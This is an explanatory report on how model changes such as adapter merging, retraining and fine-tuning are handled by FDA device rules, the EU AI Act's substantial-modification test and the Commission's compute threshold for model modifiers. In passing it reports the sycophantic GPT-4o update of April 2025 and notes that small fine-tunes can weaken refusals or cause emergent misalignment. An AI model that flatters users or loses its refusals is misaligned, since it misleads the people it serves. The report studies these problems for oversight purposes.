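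Rounding prevents an operator from reliably undoing a merge by subtracting the adapter. Many models store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format whose values are about 0.0039 apart between 0.5 and 1, and about 0.00195 apart just below 0.5. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the adapter adds 0.0015. The sum, 0.5015, rounds back to 0.5, so the merge doesn't change the weight. If the operator later subtracts 0.0015 to undo the merge, the result, 0.4985, rounds to about 0.498, and the weight no longer has its original value.

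The same rounding means that a test of the separate adapter may not apply to the merged model. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), only 34% of the learned update survived merging into BF16, although the researchers had allowed for the rounding in training. Coarser formats lose more of the update. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) found that after a simple merge into 4-bit weights, a model scored 75.6% on a task, barely above the 74.0% it scored without the adapter. If an adapter strengthens refusals, merging could remove most of that protection while the configuration still lists the adapter.

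Researchers have started to check whether merging adapters into a model changes its answers. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) set a rule in advance that results from merged models would count only if those models gave the same answers as the separate adapters on at least 99% of 3,406 prompts. Merging weakened the effect of one training method on both models tested, so the study used separate adapters for all but one of its results.

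Operators merge adapters partly for speed, but the gain can be small. In *Sol-H3* (2026), merging made generation about 3% faster than the best arrangement that kept the adapter separate, but it also changed the outputs. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) kept the adapter separate, which used an extra 42 megabytes and added no measurable time.

A merge can still be reversed if someone keeps the original base file, because the operator can verify that file by its hash and load it. For an open-weight model, the developer's published copy is usually enough. Evaluators should test the merged file itself, after rounding, because that is what users get.

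### User memories that become training data

Suppose a developer trains its next model on conversations and memories from the current product. Before training, a memory affects one user, who can read and delete it. Afterwards, its influence is in weights that serve everyone and that only the developer can change. The persistence, scope, controller and reversibility of that influence have all changed, even if the stored text is the same.

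Removing the information now requires both deleting the saved memory, which leaves the weights unchanged, and returning to the previous model, which leaves the memory in the user's account. If only the memory is deleted, the model might later repeat the fact from its weights, and the memory software could save it again.

*Agentic Unlearning* (2026) proposes removing information from memory and weights together. To clear memory, the system follows links from the original memory to the summaries and other notes that depend on it, keeping any notes that also rest on other sources. This can be thorough if the links are complete. A separate procedure suppresses the information in the weights but, as with other selective repairs, it may hide the information without removing it.

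One memory among millions may leave no detectable trace in a model trained on them, so removing its influence exactly will often take more effort than the harm justifies. A pattern shared by many memories is more worrying. If many customer service agents have each saved a note that refunds earn high ratings, training on those notes could make the new model give refunds too readily, and nobody could then find the fault by reading a file.

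The training makes assessment easier in one respect, because the developer can test a single candidate before release instead of a different memory for each user. To make use of this, the developer needs to search the training data for such patterns and write tests for them. It also needs to record which memories went into each version and keep a checkpoint from before they were added. Without that record and checkpoint, a developer that is later asked to remove a user's information has to either repair the model selectively or do a much longer retraining run.

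## Locked and adaptive algorithms in medical device regulation

Companies generally need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell medical devices in the United States, and they usually have to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Software that learns during use might therefore need a new application each time learning would change it in such a way. The FDA addressed this problem in an April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, which describes algorithms as ranging from locked to adaptive.

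A locked algorithm gives the same result whenever it receives the same input, and does not change with use. FDA's examples are static look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. It first learns how to change, for instance from new cases in a training database, then updates when the new version goes into service. After the update, the same input may produce a different output. The AI devices that FDA had authorised by 2019 were typically locked.

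### Four systems that test the definitions

The definitions suit a program that reads an X-ray and returns a score, but they work less well for some systems now in use.

| System | Same input, same result? | Changes with use? | Class under the 2019 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model that samples its answers | No | No | Neither |
| Frozen model with a refreshed document index | Only if the retrieved passages count as input | No | Locked or neither |
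| Model that the manufacturer retrains every year | Yes, between releases | Not between releases | Locked between releases, though the retraining fits "adaptive" |
| Model that updates itself every night from its own use | Yes, during the day | Yes | Adaptive |

Suppose the frozen language model sorts referral letters, and labels one letter "urgent" with probability 0.9 and "routine" with probability 0.1. Two runs on that letter agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so nearly one repeat in five gives a different result. The model fails the test for a locked algorithm even though nothing about it has changed and its measured error rate still applies. The test could fix this by comparing probabilities instead of single results. A system would then count as locked if p(y | x), the probability of result y given input x, stayed the same as on the day of the assessment.

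The refreshed index leads to the opposite mistake. Someone who counts the retrieved passages as input can call the system locked, even if a new treatment guideline has just reversed its advice. FDA gives a *static* look-up table as an example of a locked algorithm, which suggests that a document store that staff keep editing shouldn't qualify. But "adaptive" doesn't fit either, because editing documents is hardly a learning process.

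The yearly and nightly models go through the same two stages at different speeds, and the 2019 definitions don't specify how often an algorithm must change to count as adaptive. According to Zagoudis (2019), Scott Gottlieb, then head of the FDA, instead considered an algorithm locked if the manufacturer alone could modify it and had to check each change manually. The yearly model would count as locked under this test, and so would a nightly one if an employee checked every version.

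FDA later moved towards Gottlieb's test. Its December 2024 guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribed in *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), uses "continuous learning" for changes that software makes automatically. A yearly automatic update would therefore count as continuous learning, while a nightly update that a person approves would not. Human approval is weak protection, though, if that person has only a few hours to test each version.

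The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines continuous learning as incremental training that goes on while an AI system is in operation. This definition sorts the four cases more neatly. The nightly model counts as learning continuously whoever approves its updates, and random sampling doesn't affect whether a system qualifies. But refreshing an index also falls outside the definition, so a system that doesn't learn continuously can still start giving different advice overnight.

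### The predetermined change control plan

In the 2019 paper, FDA also proposed the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer get later changes authorised together with the original device. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. A manufacturer doesn't need a new application for a change made according to an authorised plan. Plans are optional, and manufacturers can use them for any kind of device.

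FDA issued its final guidance on change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The reissue replaced the earlier text but kept the plan's three parts. It also explains when a change still requires a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The details below come from the December 2024 text.

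**Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change and the performance the device must reach after it. FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A change might improve accuracy through retraining on new data, let the device accept images from another make of scanner, or adapt it to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. All changes must stay within the device's intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make changes, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every device will get the same ones.

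The **modification protocol** is the part of the plan that covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The developers must not have access to the test data, and the manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one, which helps catch the gradual decline in performance that repeated small approvals can allow. If a version fails for reasons connected with the plan, the manufacturer does not release the version and records the failure. FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider when they would return devices to an earlier version.

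**Impact assessment.** The manufacturer describes the benefits and risks of each change by comparing a device with only that change to the unmodified device. It then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Five optional changes allow 2⁵ = 32 versions of a device, so there is good reason to keep the list short.

Manufacturers have to follow the plan closely. FDA would generally treat a device that departs from it as adulterated and misbranded, and can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

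### A change inside the plan and one outside it

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when an AI model detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's.

FDA gives no figures, so suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points, which puts the lower limit at 88%. The retrained model gives significantly fewer false alarms and detects 1,790 of 2,000 test episodes, or 89.5%. With that many episodes, the margin of error is about 1.3 points, so the true sensitivity is probably at least 88.2%. This is above the limit, and the change is inside the plan. The manufacturer updates the label, tells users and records what it did, but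 does not submit a new application to FDA.

If the manufacturer had tested only 1,000 episodes and detected 895, the measured sensitivity would also have been 89.5%, but with a margin of error of 1.9 points. The true figure could then have been as low as 87.6%, and the same model would have failed because the test was too small.

In FDA's second scenario, a retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to add this to the device's approved uses. The model's sensitivity and false alarm rate are unchanged. The plan has no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must apply again. The change falls outside the plan because it adds a new claim about what the device can do. This would be true however little the weights had changed.

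A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer carries it out differently. In another example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model as intended, but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in its protocol, so it also needs a new application.

At a webinar in January 2025, FDA staff said the guidance also covers generative AI but contains no specific recommendations for it. A plan for a medical chatbot would need pass marks for every kind of behavior that retraining might change. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o did not measure sycophancy, and the April 2025 update would have passed under a plan with the same gap.

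### Version control for plans and devices

A plan has its own title and version number, which FDA includes in the letter authorising the device. According to the webinar, a manufacturer should have only one authorised plan per device, and the plan applies only to the version of the device it was authorised with. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan has to seek new authorisation for both the modified device and the plan. In that application, it summarises the changes it has already made under the plan so that FDA staff know the current state of the device. FDA does not intend to review those changes again.

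The device's label should describe the user's version, including any changes made for that site. If the device carries a unique device identifier, a new version needs a new identifier. A hospital can therefore learn more about which version it is using than most customers of AI services can, but it still has to trust that the manufacturer's label matches the software.

Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, a competitor must compare its product with the version from before those changes, unless FDA has since cleared the changed version in a later application. This prevents a series of changes that FDA authorised only in advance from becoming the standard for the next product.

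### Whether any authorised device learns in use

FDA is willing to consider devices that update themselves. Nicholas Petrick, an official at the webinar, confirmed that the guidance applies to continuously learning AI. The December 2024 text recommends that manufacturers set limits on the range of automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying.

FDA's guidance and webinar establish that a manufacturer can apply to sell a device that learns continuously in use, but neither names one that FDA has authorised. In all six of the guidance's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer makes the changes. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) wrote in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* that regulators had so far approved only locked systems.

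The version rules would also be awkward for a device that updates every night. If each update counted as a new version, each device would need 365 identifiers a year, and a doctor who looked up last month's test results would be reading about a version about 30 updates old.

European aviation guidance is more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that learn offline and stay frozen in operation.

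### Locking as the safe default

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, argue that both the distinction between locked and adaptive systems and FDA's 2019 proposal miss the main risks of medical AI. They give three examples, all of which can affect a locked device: concept drift, in which the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes; covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes; and instability, in which small differences in the data can greatly alter the results.

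Covariate shift can lower a locked program's sensitivity. Suppose a program detects 95% of severe cases of a disease and 70% of mild ones. In a trial where 80% of the cases are severe, its overall sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. At a clinic where only 40% are severe, it is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. The program misses twice the proportion of cases at the clinic, and a version check would not reveal the problem because the software is identical.

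Babic and colleagues recommend that regulators work with others to continuously monitor how systems work as their surroundings change. FDA has since included monitoring in its guidance on plans. But a manufacturer can keep its device locked and never file a plan, in which case the monitoring advice doesn't apply, even though the device still carries the risks that Babic and colleagues list.

Locking does not keep a device safe, but it does prevent some failures. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that an attacker who feeds false data to a locked system can affect only individual outputs, whereas in an adaptive system the damage can carry over into all future uses. An adaptive system can also learn a misleading pattern after approval. They cite a program that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because of a true but misleading correlation in its training data. In a locked system,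 evaluators have a chance to find such an error before release. Both kinds of device therefore need monitoring, and adaptive ones need more of it.

Hatherley and Sparrow argue that this debate has concentrated on change over time, which they call diachronic evolution, and neglected synchronic variation, the differences between copies of a system at the same moment. If each hospital's copy learns from that hospital's patients, the copies will come to differ. This undermines the system's sameness across hospitals, just as change over time undermines its constancy.

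Variation between sites creates problems even if every copy improves on average. Regulators would have to monitor each copy, and patients who moved to another hospital could face different risks from a product with the same name. Doctors who worked at two hospitals would have to learn how far to trust each version. More copies also make it more likely that at least one goes badly wrong. If each of 200 copies independently had a 1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be 87%.

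Manufacturers can avoid this variation with federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model together while each keeps its own data. Every hospital then gets the same version, and regulators have one system to assess. But a shared model may do worse for patients who differ from the majority, and some hospitals can't afford the computing equipment. Hatherley and Sparrow treat the choice as an ethical one, because preventing differences between sites may harm patients whom a local version would have served better. *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* (Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues) raises the prior question of whether treating patients with adaptive systems is a form of research on them.

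FDA allows versions of a device made for particular sites. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the model for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the sites where it applies. A plan for local changes must explain which local conditions justify them. Testing the changes also requires enough local data, which small hospitals may not have. With 300 episodes of instability to test on, a hospital's own version of the intensive care monitor would have to detect at least 274 of them, or 91.3%, to show that its sensitivity was above 88%. This required score is higher than the original device's, even though the test allows the local version to be slightly worse.

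## Substantial modification of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lets companies plan changes in advance, much as the FDA's change control plans do, but for many systems the company that writes the plan also approves it. The Act calls this company the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

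An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to have a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, which includes uses in education, employment and law enforcement. The second is to be a product covered by one of the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product, if an outside body must check the product.

### The test in Articles 3 and 43

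Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current definitions. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the Act covers both a frozen model and one that retrains itself every night. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk says that a system's evolution has in principle no legal consequences, but that providers of high-risk systems should anticipate it.

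Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that meets two conditions:

substantial modification = unplanned AND (compliance affected OR purpose altered)

This gives three questions to ask about any change to a high-risk system.

1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, it is not a substantial modification.
2. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements?
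3. Does it alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system?

An unplanned change is substantial if the answer to either of the last two questions is yes. Article 43(4), quoted in *Article 43 conformity assessment*, then requires a new assessment even if the same customer keeps using the system.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, or to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. "Determined" seems stricter than "foreseen", because a provider can foresee that a system's accuracy will drift without having determined how far. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written by Daniel Schnurr for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. Without that condition,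 a provider could exempt any change by writing in the documentation that its system will learn.

The second question is the vaguest, because "affected" could mean that the system no longer complies, or only that the old evidence no longer shows that it does. The second reading makes more sense, since a provider often can't know whether a changed system complies without retesting it.

A change the provider planned in advance doesn't need a new assessment, but the system must still meet the Act's requirements. Article 15(4), as given in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The provider of a system that continues to learn must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. For example, a hiring tool might receive 100 applicants from each of two equally able groups and shortlist 60 from one and 40 from the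 other. The employer finds out how well people perform only if it hires them, so most of the successful hires in the next round of training data will come from the first group, and the tool may come to favour that group even more.

### An artifact defined by foresight

The answer to the first question is in the provider's own documents. They also largely determine the answer to the third, because Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. In law, the assessed system is therefore the range of versions and uses that the provider described, which may be much wider than a single version. Whether a system still counts as the assessed one depends on that description, not on how many of its weights have changed.

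CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. Suppose two vendors sell the same hiring tool and retrain it every month. The first assessed only the version it released, so it has to check each month whether retraining has affected compliance. The second also assessed the retraining method and set limits, requiring accuracy of at least 85% and a gap of no more than five percentage points between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women. The second vendor doesn't need to reassess the tool as long as each new version stays within those limits.

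The second vendor needed evidence at the start that every version within the limits would meet all the requirements, which is harder to provide than evidence about one version. If the limits leave out something important, such as the treatment of disabled applicants, a version can stay within them and still be unlawful.

Before a hiring tool is released, no outside body checks the limits its vendor sets on later changes. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) explains that providers of most Annex III systems, including those used in employment, follow an internal procedure without a notified body, the Act's term for an approved outside assessor. A national authority can object later, but until then the vendor decides both how much change to allow and whether its evidence supports that amount. This is a serious weakness because the test for substantial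 modification depends heavily on the first assessment.

### Changes to a hiring tool

In CERRE's first case, a retailer buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its human resources staff later use the tool to assess existing employees for promotion, give it performance reviews and attendance records, and add a feature that analyses video recordings. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification, because promotion is a separate high-risk use and the new data and feature may create new risks.

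CERRE also describes four smaller changes and leaves open whether they count as substantial modifications. The answers below follow from the wording of the Act, but no authority has confirmed them.

| Change | Planned? | Compliance affected? | Purpose altered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its jobs | Only if the assessment covered other jobs | Possibly, if the tests used only entry-level applicants | Probably, if the documents limit the tool to entry-level jobs |
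| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Yes, if the documents describe the retraining and its limits | Yes, if results for some group worsen enough | No |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Arguably, because the vendor supplied the settings | Possibly | No |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Seldom in any detail | Probably, if accuracy changes significantly | No |

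**Routine retraining** is the easiest of the four to plan. Under the second vendor's limits, the assessment still covers a version that widens the gap between men and women from three points to four. A version that widens it to eight points is outside the plan, and the change is probably substantial because it affects how the tool treats applicants. It is unclear whether a tool that staff retrain once a year "continues to learn" in the sense of Article 43(4), but Article 3(23) exempts planned changes to any high-risk system, whether or not it continues to learn.

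Scoring weights here are how much each criterion counts towards an applicant's score, not the weights inside the model. A vendor that provides a screen for adjusting them has clearly foreseen that customers will do so, but may not have tested the results. Five criteria with settings from 0 to 10 allow 11⁵ = 161,051 combinations. Changing the cut-off can also change the outcome. If the tool shortlists 40% of men and 38% of women with a cut-off of 70 points, but 60% and 50% with a cut-off of 60, lowering the cut-off widens the gap from two percentage points to ten without changing the model. The vendor's safest course is to test the extremes and block settings outside the tested range.

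The swapped model is harder to plan for, since the new model may not have existed when the vendor carried out its assessment. CERRE raises the possibility that the rule for continued learning might cover the swap, but replacing a model is not really learning. The vendor could instead plan a procedure for the swap, such as repeating all the original tests with the same pass marks. The Act does not settle whether this counts as planning the change. A vendor that requests its model through an alias has the further problem that the model's developer can make the swap without the vendor doing anything.

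### When a customer becomes the provider

A customer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. The original vendor then stops being the provider "of that specific AI system", under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. In CERRE's first case, the retailer would have to carry out its own conformity assessment, while the vendor would remain the provider of the unmodified tool it sells to other customers.

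The retailer can't easily assess a model it didn't build, so the vendor must help. CERRE complained in June 2026 that the extent of this help was undefined. The July amendment lists technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But CERRE found no direct duty on the customer to tell the vendor about the modification, so a vendor may not know that it owes any help.

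A customer can also become a provider by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. CERRE gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though nobody altered the model. The original provider doesn't have to cooperate if it clearly ruled out such uses.

The law is much less clear about staff who use the company's general assistant to summarise CVs, or to compare candidates' skills before ranking them by hand. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary customers into providers. There is also no earlier conformity assessment to compare this use with, so the first of the three questions can't be answered.

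### A hospital with four linked systems

In CERRE's second case, a hospital has connected four high-risk systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications within 30 days of an operation. System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward and raises the alarm sooner for patients A rated high-risk. System D uses C's results to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

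System A's vendor then retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor planned the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C may now receive scores outside the range their vendors tested, and C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

CERRE gives no figures, so suppose A used to rate 800 patients low-risk, of whom 2%, or 16, deteriorated on the ward. The old version overestimated the risk for 200 elderly patients and rated them high-risk. The new version correctly lowers their scores, which moves them into the low-risk group, but 8% of them, another 16, deteriorate. The low-risk group now has 1,000 patients, of whom 32 deteriorate. C will raise the alarm later for the 16 elderly patients among them than it would have before the update. A's estimates have improved, but C's alarm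 settings were right only for the old groups.

The three questions don't reveal this problem. The change to A was planned, and nobody changed B or C. Only the inputs to B and C are different, which is a failure of coverage. The update to A could be seen as an unplanned change to one larger system made up of all four, but nobody assessed that larger system, and CERRE finds it unclear who would be responsible for it.

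Other parts of the Act may help, including the duty to monitor systems after release. It would be better if A's vendor warned the hospital before each update and the hospital ran old patient records through all four systems with the new scores. This would show which alarms came later with the old version of A than with the new one.

### Product safety law

The Act takes the idea of substantial modification from the EU's general law on product safety. The Commission's 2022 Blue Guide, which explains that law, treats a modified product as new if three conditions hold: the change to its performance, purpose or type was not foreseen in the initial risk assessment; the hazard has changed or the risk has increased; and someone supplies the product or, where relevant, puts it into service.

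The AI Act's test is broader in one respect, because an unplanned change of purpose counts as a substantial modification even if the risk has not increased. The Blue Guide also says that manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification hasn't affected. This works well for a machine with a new safety guard, since an engineer can see that the guard doesn't affect the motor. It is less useful for a retrained neural network, because every weight may have changed and only testing can show which behaviour has stayed the same.

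The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, has a definition of substantial modification that closely resembles the one in Article 3(23) of the AI Act. CERRE recommends borrowing the method in the Commission's draft guidance on that law, which is to check whether a software update creates risks the original assessment did not anticipate, such as a new way to attack the product. The Commission has since released practical guidance on the law (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

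Medical devices have their own EU rules on significant changes, which apply alongside the AI Act. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the two sets of rules interact when a device continues to learn. A manufacturer might satisfy Article 43(4) by planning the learning in advance and still not know whether medical device law requires another assessment.

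### Dates and missing guidelines

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, such as medical devices. It also moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add matching requirements to that law by 2 August 2028.

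Older systems get a further exemption. If a vendor has lawfully sold at least one copy of a hiring tool in the EU before December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model to private employers without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. The amendment leaves unclear whether a "significant change" is the same as a substantial modification, and whether retraining counts as a significant change. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to keep old designs unchanged, even when a redesign would make the tools safer.

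AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. They do not appear to have come out by late November 2026. The draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May instead help companies decide whether a system is high-risk, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The newest Commission document on high-risk systems that Uuk (2026) covers in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* is a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights. Technical standards are also late. Only one, on how providers manage quality, was ready according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

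CERRE suggests that the guidelines should list changes that do and do not count as substantial, and should cover changes to prompts, filters and human oversight as well as to models. Including oversight is important because if an employer stops having a person review the tool's rejections, the system may no longer meet the human oversight requirement, even though none of its components has changed.

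CERRE also wants routine updates to be generally exempt from the substantial-modification test. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which its paper appeared, and they would benefit from such an exemption. But to prevent abuse, the paper also proposes letting authorities require a periodic check of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. This check would matter most for unplanned updates, whose small effects can add up unnoticed. Fixed limits on planned changes already cap the total change in whatever they apply to.

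## Modified general-purpose and frontier models in law and company policy

The EU's test for a substantial modification applies to high-risk systems. Many of these systems run on general-purpose models, which the AI Act regulates separately. Providers of these models must document them, follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model takes on some or all of these duties if it becomes the provider of the modified model.

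### The one-third threshold

The Act doesn't specify how large a modification has to be. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company becomes the provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

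The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. For many large language models, the Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training computation, P the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. A fine-tune that updates all the weights has the same P as the original, so P cancels out when the two are compared:

C_fine-tune / C_original ≈ D_fine-tune / D_original

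In practice, then, the threshold is about a third as much text as the developer used in the first place.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 100 billion weights on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A customer then fine-tunes it on 33 billion tokens, using a thousandth of that computation. The threshold is 11 trillion tokens, more than 300 times what the customer used. A hospital that trained the model once on 10,000 consultation notes of 1,000 tokens each would use only 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of the threshold. Yet fine-tuning on as little data as the hospital used can weaken a model's refusals or make it misbehave on unrelated subjects.

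Such a fine-tune could still make the customer a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the overriding test is whether the model has changed significantly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves this test out. It tells companies that they become providers specifically when they exceed one third, so a customer who read only that page would not learn that a smaller modification can also count. Neither the FAQ nor the guidelines are legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. It has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

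Customers often don't know how much computation went into the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other. The fixed threshold can be much stricter than the ordinary one. If a developer used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the ordinary threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁶. A modification that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes less than 2% of the original computation, but exceeds the fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Two customers could therefore make the same modification and have different duties because only one of them knew the original figure.

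The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the start of the main pre-training run, including changes after release, as part of the same model's life. It chose this broad definition because developers merge, compress and retrain models so often that it is hard to tell where one ends and the next begins. The sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 was the same model as its predecessor by this definition. But the provider of a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing the risks throughout the model's life.

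When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the customer supplies the data, but the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission decides case by case who has modified the model, and considers control over the weights a potentially important factor. If it attributes the change to the developer, the fine-tuned version remains part of the original model, and the developer's continuing duties cover it.

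### Measuring effort or effect

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that a computation threshold alone is not enough. They would combine it with "consequence scanning", in which the modifier checks whether a change introduces a new risk or makes an existing one worse. As Afdideh and colleagues summarise their criticism, the threshold may miss techniques that can alter behaviour substantially with almost no computation. These include knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts in the weights, and activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activity while it runs.

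Capabilities can also grow more than expected from the amount of computation used. *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* cites research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training would have. Such a result is a problem for the threshold, which is meant partly to track capability.

The Commission says it based the test on computation because very many companies have to work out whether they are providers, and it wanted a test that is simple to check. Computation combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. It acknowledges that computation is an imperfect proxy for capability and says it may change its approach. It expects that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

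Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who work in legal compliance, object in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that customers may find the computation hard to estimate. This is a real difficulty near the one-third threshold, but most customers are far from it. The hospital with 10 million tokens can tell that it used far less than a third of the original model's computation without an accurate figure for that model. Consequence scanning would give a less certain answer and take more work, because each modifier would have to judge the risks of its own change.

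The simple threshold is a reasonable way to decide who does the paperwork but a poor guide to whether an old safety assessment still applies. Lowering it wouldn't solve this. If the original model has no systemic risk, a modifier that becomes a provider mainly has to document its changes and new training data. If the original does have systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the full set of safety duties, including notifying the Commission within two weeks. Most fine-tunes need something in between, with the relevant safety tests repeated and some added for the new data.

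Hacker and Holweg's proposal for joint testing comes closer. The original developer would test the base model on general benchmarks, and the customer would test the modified version in its intended setting. If the developer also keeps the base model available, an investigator can give both versions the same prompt and see which produces the fault. The comparison may not settle who is responsible, though. In emergent misalignment, only the modified model misbehaves, but the behaviour may draw on a pattern already in the base model.

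The guidelines' rules on modifiers also don't explain how to add up several modifications. If three companies modify a model in turn, each using 20% as much computation as the original training, none crosses the threshold, although together they use 60%. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* lists fine-tuning along the supply chain among several areas where the rules' scope may create loopholes.

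### Similarly safe models in the Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets them reuse earlier assessments in two ways. They needn't repeat any part of a model's previous assessment that is still appropriate. They can also skip some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with another model, called the safe reference model. They make this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

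The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have completed the code's full assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and a report sent to the EU's AI Office. The developer must know enough about the model's design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, and the code assumes this is so if the developer built the model. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

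The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- After looking for risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any way for the harm to happen that is materially different from those for the reference model.
- On relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, all the new model's scores are equal to or below the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
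- No known difference in design, capabilities, behaviour, access to tools or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

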